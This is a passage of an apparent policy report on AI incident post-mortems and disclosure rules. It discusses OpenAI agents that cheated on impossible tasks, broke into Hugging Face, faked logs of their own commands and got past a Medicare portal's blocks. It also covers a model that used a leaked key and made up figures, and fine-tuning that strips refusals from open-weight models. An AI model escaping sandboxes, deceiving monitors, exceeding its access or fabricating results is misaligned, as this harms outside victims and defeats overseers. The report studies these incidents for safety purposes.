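Developers can also replay the incident with new safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its searches after learning what to search for, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack. A page also doesn't help if the person who gets it lets the test continue, as happened on June 27. Unannounced drills would show whether staff now respond differently.

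In another early experiment, agents given the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. That is a large improvement, but METR traces the main message board to a single agent, so a few determined agents may be enough to start a similar incident.

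### Where OpenAI's account and METR's differ

The two reports agree on most of the events. Both identify the unreleased research model as the main one involved, and METR estimates that it accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. Both also say that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement is useful because METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, but the reports aren't fully independent because OpenAI drew on METR's work.

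OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since agents who could already calculate the flags had little use for solutions. But OpenAI's explanation is partly right, because agents did download private files from a closely related test. The remedy depends on the motive. Hiding the answers better would help against agents that want to steal them, but might make no difference to agents that want to know how the scorer works.

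Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account from Hugging Face, the victim, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. He was judging from its actions, but the chains of thought show that agents could be careful and still know they were doing something they shouldn't.

The reports also conflict on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. These were small, obvious tests, and OpenAI and METR may be talking about different logs. But the transcripts are the main evidence for the investigation, so OpenAI should explain how both statements can be true.

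OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" involving a rare combination of events. That is a fair description of the attack's size but a less convincing one of the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI's own report describes agents leaving each other notes in May and cheating more as training went on. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

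### The limits of the investigation

METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The extra visits changed the results considerably, and a report published after the original two days would have been much weaker. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. The later set was much broader and contained a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

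The investigators couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could read what its agents had done but couldn't change the task or the instructions to see what would have made them stop. This made it hard to tell which of several possible causes, all present at once, explained the attack.

The investigators also had far too much to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. The agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents could also be too charitable. One reported that an attacker had tried to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in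 the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though METR found no specific case of this.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigators therefore couldn't check OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May, its response to the alerts or its repairs. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, which METR considers one of the central questions after a serious incident, according to The Decoder.

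OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the text notes any omission that is important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. Few investigators are this candid, but that influence is still a reason to want some investigations by people who don't depend on being invited back.

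### Stating what remains unknown

A large share of the agents in the attack, including all of the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down but doesn't know what, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain it. The shutdown may be a trivial technical matter, but it could also mean that the attack shrank by accident and might otherwise have gone much further.

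Developers should list such gaps in one place. METR's report has a long section on its limitations. OpenAI's has none, so readers have to piece together its uncertainties from phrases such as "no evidence". Developers should specify whether that phrase means that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had no logs to search.

Early accounts will also contain mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on July 27, describes "an OpenAI model" breaking out of its sandbox. A month later, accounts of the incident described two models and hundreds of cooperating agents. OpenAI also revised its own description to add that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are fine if the company dates them, since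 readers can then see what it knew at each point.

### Two post-mortems of ordinary product faults

A post-mortem can sometimes get much closer to a complete explanation. Two accounts from 2025 of faults in released products show what helps.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It said the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so the new signal is a plausible cause. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part" when combined. To find out how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations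 of changes and compare them.

OpenAI was clearer about its safeguards. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and trials with users looked good.

Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem comes closer to fully explaining the causes. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse, and Anthropic found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change on August 29 made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was caused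 by a fault in a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for a chip) and sometimes made the model skip the most probable next word.

For each bug, Anthropic described what had triggered it, which models it affected and how engineers had fixed it. It also explained that the problem had lasted so long because its tests weren't sensitive enough to detect the faults, the three bugs produced confusingly different symptoms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. Anthropic could confirm the compiler fault for only one model and suspected it in others.

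Anthropic had an easier job than the people investigating the Hugging Face attack, because its engineers could undo a change and see whether the fault went away. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler error. OpenAI could come closest to this by training a model again without rewarding it for cheating, putting it back in a sealed copy of the test, and counting how many agents still try to get out. A full repeat would be very expensive, but OpenAI could try it with a smaller model.

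## Sharing the post-mortem with regulators, other developers and the public

A full post-mortem is most useful to the developer that wrote it. Other people need only parts of it, and some need those parts long before the investigation ends. For example, if an agent has broken into a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know immediately which files the agent read, but it can wait for the section on how the developer trains its models.

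### What each recipient needs

The developer should notify victims first, because their systems may still be open to attack. Victims need the times of the intrusion, the addresses and accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, and a person to call. The developer should also describe the flaw the agent exploited, since victims have to fix it, but can leave out the model's training methods and the names of other victims. A reasonable deadline for this notice is one day after the developer has good grounds to suspect its own model. The developer of an open-weight model often can't send this notice, because it has no record of who is running the model.

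Regulators have to decide whether the danger is continuing and whether anyone else needs a warning. They need a short report within days and an account of the causes and corrective actions later. If the law keeps these reports confidential, the developer has little reason to withhold more than personal data and working passwords.

Other developers want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. After the Hugging Face attack, the most useful facts for them were that agents had escaped through a shared package service and that many of the agents' tasks were impossible. A developer can share such facts within a week or so without revealing its model's design. These warnings matter because companies share suppliers. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of the three developers had noticed early and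 told the others, they could have checked the same settings.

Testers need enough detail to recreate the incident, including the task, the instructions, the tools and the network settings. Testers who use the same infrastructure need a warning before their next run. An incident can also undermine a tester's earlier conclusions. After a serious incident or near miss, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must update the risk report they give the regulator, even if it involved only a similar model.

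The public needs to know what happened, whom it affected, and what the developer still doesn't know. Publication can wait until victims have fixed the vulnerability, but it shouldn't wait until the developer has answered every question.

### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

Three sets of rules specifically cover incidents at frontier developers. The European column below is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and California's definition and deadlines are taken from Sidhu and colleagues. The information on New York's deadline and new office comes from Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law.

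| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | California's definition |
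| When the clock starts | When the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved | When the company discovers the incident | When the company determines that an incident occurred |
| First report due | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order of the harms above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
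| Whether it is public | No general duty to publish incident reports | No, but the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | The new office will issue yearly reports |
| In force | Since August 2025 for companies that sign; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date for New York. Before that date, developers have no duty to report under the RAISE Act.

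The European rules handle uncertainty best, because companies report in stages. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, and the company's response. The company must say what it doesn't know yet, so it can't reasonably use missing facts as an excuse for not reporting. The full analysis of causes can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

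All three leave out a lot. California's AI safety law, SB 53, may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026. The law's category for loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. Its clause on deception might cover the attack, since agents tried to fool a scorer they imagined. But a company could argue that the clause is about escaping the developer's controls, or that the attack didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The clause also excludes tests designed to provoke deception.

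An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have reached even fewer cases, because it tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The term "control incident" in the October 2026 guidance from three US agencies fits the Hugging Face attack much better, but that guidance is voluntary. A legislature could require a confidential report after a control incident and keep the harm-based definitions for heavier duties.

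None of the three sets of rules requires the developer to send its report to the victim. Other laws, such as those on leaks of personal data, may require the developer to tell victims, but an agent can do damage without touching personal data.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's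 *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament provide most of the timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* places the break-in early on June 19, Australian time, which was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency that runs the portal on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18. (With Australian dates throughout, the gap is 83 days.)

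If August 12 is the date of discovery, 55 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew. Better monitoring could shorten that part of the delay, but reporting deadlines can't, because they start only once the company knows or suspects something. Deadlines address the other 29 days.

| Deadline | Due date, counted from August 12 | Whether it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger (24 hours) | August 13 | No, because nobody was in physical danger |
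| EU Code, critical infrastructure (2 days) | August 14 | Probably not, because the agent did not disrupt the health system |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | August 15 | No, because the law is not yet in force and the definition doesn't fit |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | August 17 | Arguable, because it was a cyberattack, but by an internal model on an Australian system |
| EU Code, death (10 days) | August 22 | No |
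| EU Code, other serious harm (15 days) | August 27 | Unlikely, given the minor impact |
| SB 53, other critical incidents (15 days) | August 27 | Probably not, for the same reason as the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI missed every date in the table, but it may not have broken any of these rules. Even where a rule applied, the report would have gone to officials in Brussels or California, who had no duty under these rules to tell the Australian government. A country that wants to be told about attacks on its own systems needs its own law or an agreement with the regulators who receive the reports. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

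Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to notify the agency because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. The strongest argument for notifying victims early is that a victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't protect itself while the developer investigates.

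OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong address, one for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it also attracted hoaxes. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. If OpenAI had written by August 17 and the agency had taken as long to respond, the portal would have gone offline on August 22, 24 days earlier.

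OpenAI published its own disclosure rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16. The rules let any employee flag a case in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "slow track" with no fixed deadline, though OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

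The incidents that matter most to outsiders are currently the ones with no firm date. Taking longer to publish them is sensible, because an early announcement could expose a victim who hasn't fixed the flaw. But the slower process needs a deadline for telling the victim privately.

### Sharing between developers and public databases

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to frontier models, and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member that finds a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before it publishes anything. Companies outside the Forum could miss these warnings, including Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that has also disclosed an incident.

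Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works, because the shared material is confidential. But the agreement didn't settle how to report misbehaving agents. Eighteen months later, OpenAI wrote that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for such reports, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had all reported incidents months late.

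The six cases OpenAI published with its framework give some idea of how long disclosure takes. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates that include May 25, July 9 and August 9, which are 114, 69 and 38 days before publication. In one of the May cases, a model looking up earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up. With earlier disclosure, another developer could have started looking for this behaviour in its own logs in June. OpenAI now plans to publish such reports even before it has fully fixed the problem, which should shorten the delay.

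Anyone can read public incident databases, but they contain few technical details. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. The AIAAIC Repository also includes wider controversies, such as a company training a model on a competitor's images. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the two and submitted an incident to each to see how they worked. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository held 905. Both accepted submissions from anyone and had editors review them, and neither offered any incentive to report.

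Four named people had submitted about half the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and many of its reports came from large American and British news outlets. Faults that never made the news could easily be missing. The two databases had only six data fields in common, so researchers couldn't simply combine them. These figures are more than two years old, but voluntary reporting is still a problem.

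The databases are still useful for finding examples and noticing when a type of harm starts to appear, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. A rise in entries could mean more incidents, more press coverage, or a volunteer having more time to add them. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own six cases.

Developers should also make it easy for outsiders to report incidents to them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If that share is close to typical, a company that relies only on its own alerts will miss many of its failures.

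### What carries over from aviation and cybersecurity

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to NASA, whose staff remove names before sharing the lesson. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, generally waives those penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system works partly because pilots report to NASA rather than to the agency that can punish them.

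An AI version could have the same separation. A neutral body would receive reports of near misses, such as an agent that escaped its sandbox but reached no outsider, and publish the lessons without names. It could take reports from individual employees as well as companies, so someone worried about an ignored alert would have an alternative to privately messaging an outside evaluator. Sidhu and colleagues say no widely used system yet collects reports of near misses in AI.

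Anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation, because there are many thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. If a report describes about 700 agents attacking a platform that hosts AI models, readers could identify the company even with its name removed. The neutral body would have to combine several cases or delay releasing some details. A promise not to punish those who report would also give AI developers little incentive where few rules exist, whereas aviation has a regulator whose penalties people want to avoid.

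Aviation investigators also use shared categories for causes. One scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe has four levels: the organisation, its supervision, the conditions before the error, and the unsafe act. Shared categories let analysts see, for instance, that the same poor supervision led to several different accidents. AI companies could adopt shared categories without waiting for a law. They would have to revise them as the technology changes, which would make comparisons over time harder.

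Cybersecurity has *information sharing and analysis centres*, in which companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks. Members often mark each message with a colour that shows who may see it, from named recipients only to the general public. AI developers could adopt this labelling now. A company could then share details of an unpatched flaw with affected competitors and publish a less sensitive version later.

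The bigger difference between banks and AI developers is their motive for sharing. A bank that describes an attack by criminals is usually warning others about a shared threat, while an AI developer that describes an attack by its own agents is admitting a failure, perhaps to competitors. The banking model therefore suits reports of attempts to steal weights or get past safeguards better than reports of misbehaving agents, for which a neutral recipient and some legal protection would matter more.

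### Reasons for not sharing

Companies have to take liability seriously. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By August 24, a group of states had written to demand answers and Alabama had issued a subpoena, according to a release from the Alabama Attorney General (2026). After seeing this, a lawyer might well advise the next company to say as little as possible. But secrecy has legal risks too, especially if the victim later finds the intrusion in its own logs, and it leaves the victim exposed in the meantime. Liability is a reason to word a first notice carefully and separate facts from guesses, but not to withhold the notice from the victim.

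Trade secrets have almost no bearing on a notice to a victim, though they are a better reason to limit what competitors and the public see. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency described the break-in and the flaw clearly without revealing anything about how it had trained the agent. A regulator investigating the causes may need training details, but it can receive them in confidence.

Publishing a working attack can help criminals. The Medicare flaw was open until September 15, and a detailed public account before then could have led others to it. This reason for withholding details no longer applies once the victim fixes the flaw or shuts the system down, so the developer should record what it is withholding and when it will reconsider. The victim shouldn't have an unlimited veto over publication. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and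 a government might use such an agreement to avoid embarrassment after the danger has passed.

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating on things such as prices, and companies worry that regular safety meetings could look like coordination. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A description of how an agent escaped is the same sort of technical information. Developers run a greater risk if they discuss launch dates or agree to delay their models. They can reduce that risk by sharing through a neutral body, with a lawyer present and a written list of forbidden subjects.

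The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by giving companies explicit protection from liability and antitrust claims when they shared information about threats. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in 2025, so a company should check its current status before relying on it. The act would also cover only part of a post-mortem, because the address an agent attacked from is threat information, but an explanation of how the agent learned to cheat during training probably isn't.

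### The California suit and protection for reporters

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

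IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents, which is consistent with the figure of 80 because one runaway agent can affect several organisations. But outsiders can't reconcile the two numbers without a list of the incidents, and the state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

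California used OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit against the company. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. This gives companies a reason to publish less, since the state would then have less to quote. However, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of concealment, and a fuller account might have helped the company answer that charge.

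The fines alone may not deter anyone. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing old agent runs. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost much more than the fines.

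Legal protection would probably lead companies to report more near misses. Experience in aviation suggests this, and companies now have little to gain from describing an escape that nobody else noticed. Nobody has tried such protection for frontier AI, so the size of the effect is a guess. Protection could also shield negligence if it covered too much. For example, a company might ignore an alert, let a test continue and harm someone two weeks later. If filing a report protected it from being sued, the company would gain more from filing than from fixing its alerts.

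A narrow protection would avoid most of this problem. If a company reported a near miss promptly and honestly, a regulator or court couldn't use the report as evidence against the company, but could still use the logs, messages and testimony behind it. The company would lose this protection if its report was late or misleading, or if it left a known fault unrepaired. The protection also wouldn't cover incidents in which an outsider was harmed or hacked, such as the Medicare break-in and the Hugging Face attack. It could have covered an escape that OpenAI stopped inside its own network.

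Employees need broader protection than their companies, because they can lose their jobs for reporting a problem they didn't cause. The EU Code already bars its signatories from punishing employees who report systemic risks to the authorities in good faith. A neutral reporting body would need the same rule for employees who contact it.

### A template in three parts

The template below combines the European deadlines with the lessons from the Medicare case. Its deadlines are suggestions, and a shorter legal deadline always takes priority.

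| | First notice | Confidential technical report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Victims and regulators, with a short warning to testers and developers who use the same systems | Regulators in full; victims, testers and other developers get the parts they need | Everyone |
| When | Within 24 hours of reasonable suspicion for victims, and 48 hours for regulators | Within 30 days of the first notice, with updates every four weeks and a final version within 60 days of resolution | When victims have closed the flaw, or 30 days after the first notice if that is sooner |
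| What it contains | Times, systems, actions, known harm, the flaw, urgent steps, unknowns and a contact | Full timeline, model version, settings, relevant logs and reasoning, causes, failed barriers, and repairs with their test results | What happened, whom it affected, the main causes, repairs, unknowns and a dated list of corrections |
| What to withhold | Training methods and other victims' details | Working passwords and unneeded personal data; for other developers, also model design and unpatched flaws | Working attacks, personal data and genuine trade secrets, with a note wherever an omission affects the conclusions |

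If a victim hasn't closed the flaw after 30 days, the developer can publish a summary that doesn't identify the victim or the flaw and add the details later. The developer should use the same reference number for the incident in all three documents, so that a regulator can match the public account with the confidential one.

A first notice can be very short. For the Medicare portal, it might have read:

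> On June 18, 2026, at about 18:00 UTC, one of our research agents ran commands on your Medicare statistics server without permission. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a test file. We have found no evidence that it read patient records, but we are still checking. The flaw is in the public reporting interface and may still be open. Our security lead is available at any hour on the number below and can send you the logs.

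The developer should also phone the agency's security team, copy in the national cybersecurity centre, and keep trying until someone confirms they have read it.

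## Testing a model whose weights will be published

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because everyone was using it on OpenAI's own servers. It can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, because copies people have downloaded will keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

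Publishing the weights takes away most of the developer's other controls. Users can drop the filters and train away the refusals, and they can also ask the model anything without the developer seeing it or being able to ban them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

The model may become more capable after release if someone connects it to better tools, lets it work for longer, or fine-tunes it with a method nobody knew about when the developer tested it. Tests can't measure the effect of tools or methods that don't exist yet, so a developer that publishes a model just below a danger threshold takes a bigger risk than one that only sells access to a similar model.

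The developer needs to test both the model as shipped, which most people will use, and the most dangerous model a capable adversary could make from it. Few developers report the second kind of test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In *worst-case fine-tuning*, the developer acts as an adversary might and tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

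"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" studied the dangers of gpt-oss in biology and hacking. It left out the model's ability to improve AI systems, because that ability was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

They then assumed that the adversary was a technically skilled group with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could improve gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. The results depend heavily on this assumption. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, points out that the assumption excludes better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result for others to build on.

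Next, the researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, for which they blocked websites that contained the solutions. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few adversaries could match, and didn't release the modified weights.

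Finally, they compared the results with other models. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what anyone could already download. OpenAI's closed model o3 represented what an adversary might get by tricking a commercial product, so for biology they used a version without safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

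In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably set off alarms.

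Many of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems, so the hacking result could become outdated sooner than the biology result.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, and OpenAI published the weights. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and so underestimated how dangerous other open-weight models could become. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which an adversary might try to do.

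### What outside reviewers changed

Repeating the fine-tuning would have taken a lot of computing power, so OpenAI instead asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to assess its methods and results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records 22 recommendations, of which the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

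The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3 was below "High" therefore seemed to depend heavily on this test, and an early version of it had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. It also added a similar test based on procedures that experts had used but never put online, so a model couldn't have memorised them. o3 scored below the expert threshold on this test too, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing.

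One recommendation to OpenAI was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected the recommendation, arguing that removing the test would leave a major gap. That was sensible, since an imperfect test of a skill that models still lack is more informative than another test they all pass.

METR also asked what score would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds. That check matters more than usual here because a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

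OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR's review didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison with an earlier draft.

Reviewing a method costs much less than repeating the experiment, so more developers could afford it, but reviewers have to rely on the developer's own runs. A developer could let reviewers fine-tune the model on a small scale to check whether the main result holds.

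### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers can train a finished model to resist tampering, to help its safeguards survive fine-tuning. People who build such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best survive only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

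More recent results are no better. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. Five of the models had special defences. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a model that answers everything with nonsense is of little use to a criminal.

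Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The defence that lowered the worst score most cut it by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Few people would choose to use a model that weak. Most of the models were small, though a 70-billion-parameter model that Hossain and colleagues tested separately reached 0.93. These scores show that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the answers would work in a laboratory.

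The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some using the full collection of text and others a filtered version.

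The filter first looked for listed terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents during the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version,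 and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training.

The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless stand-in questions and data cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous data would probably be harder to get, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

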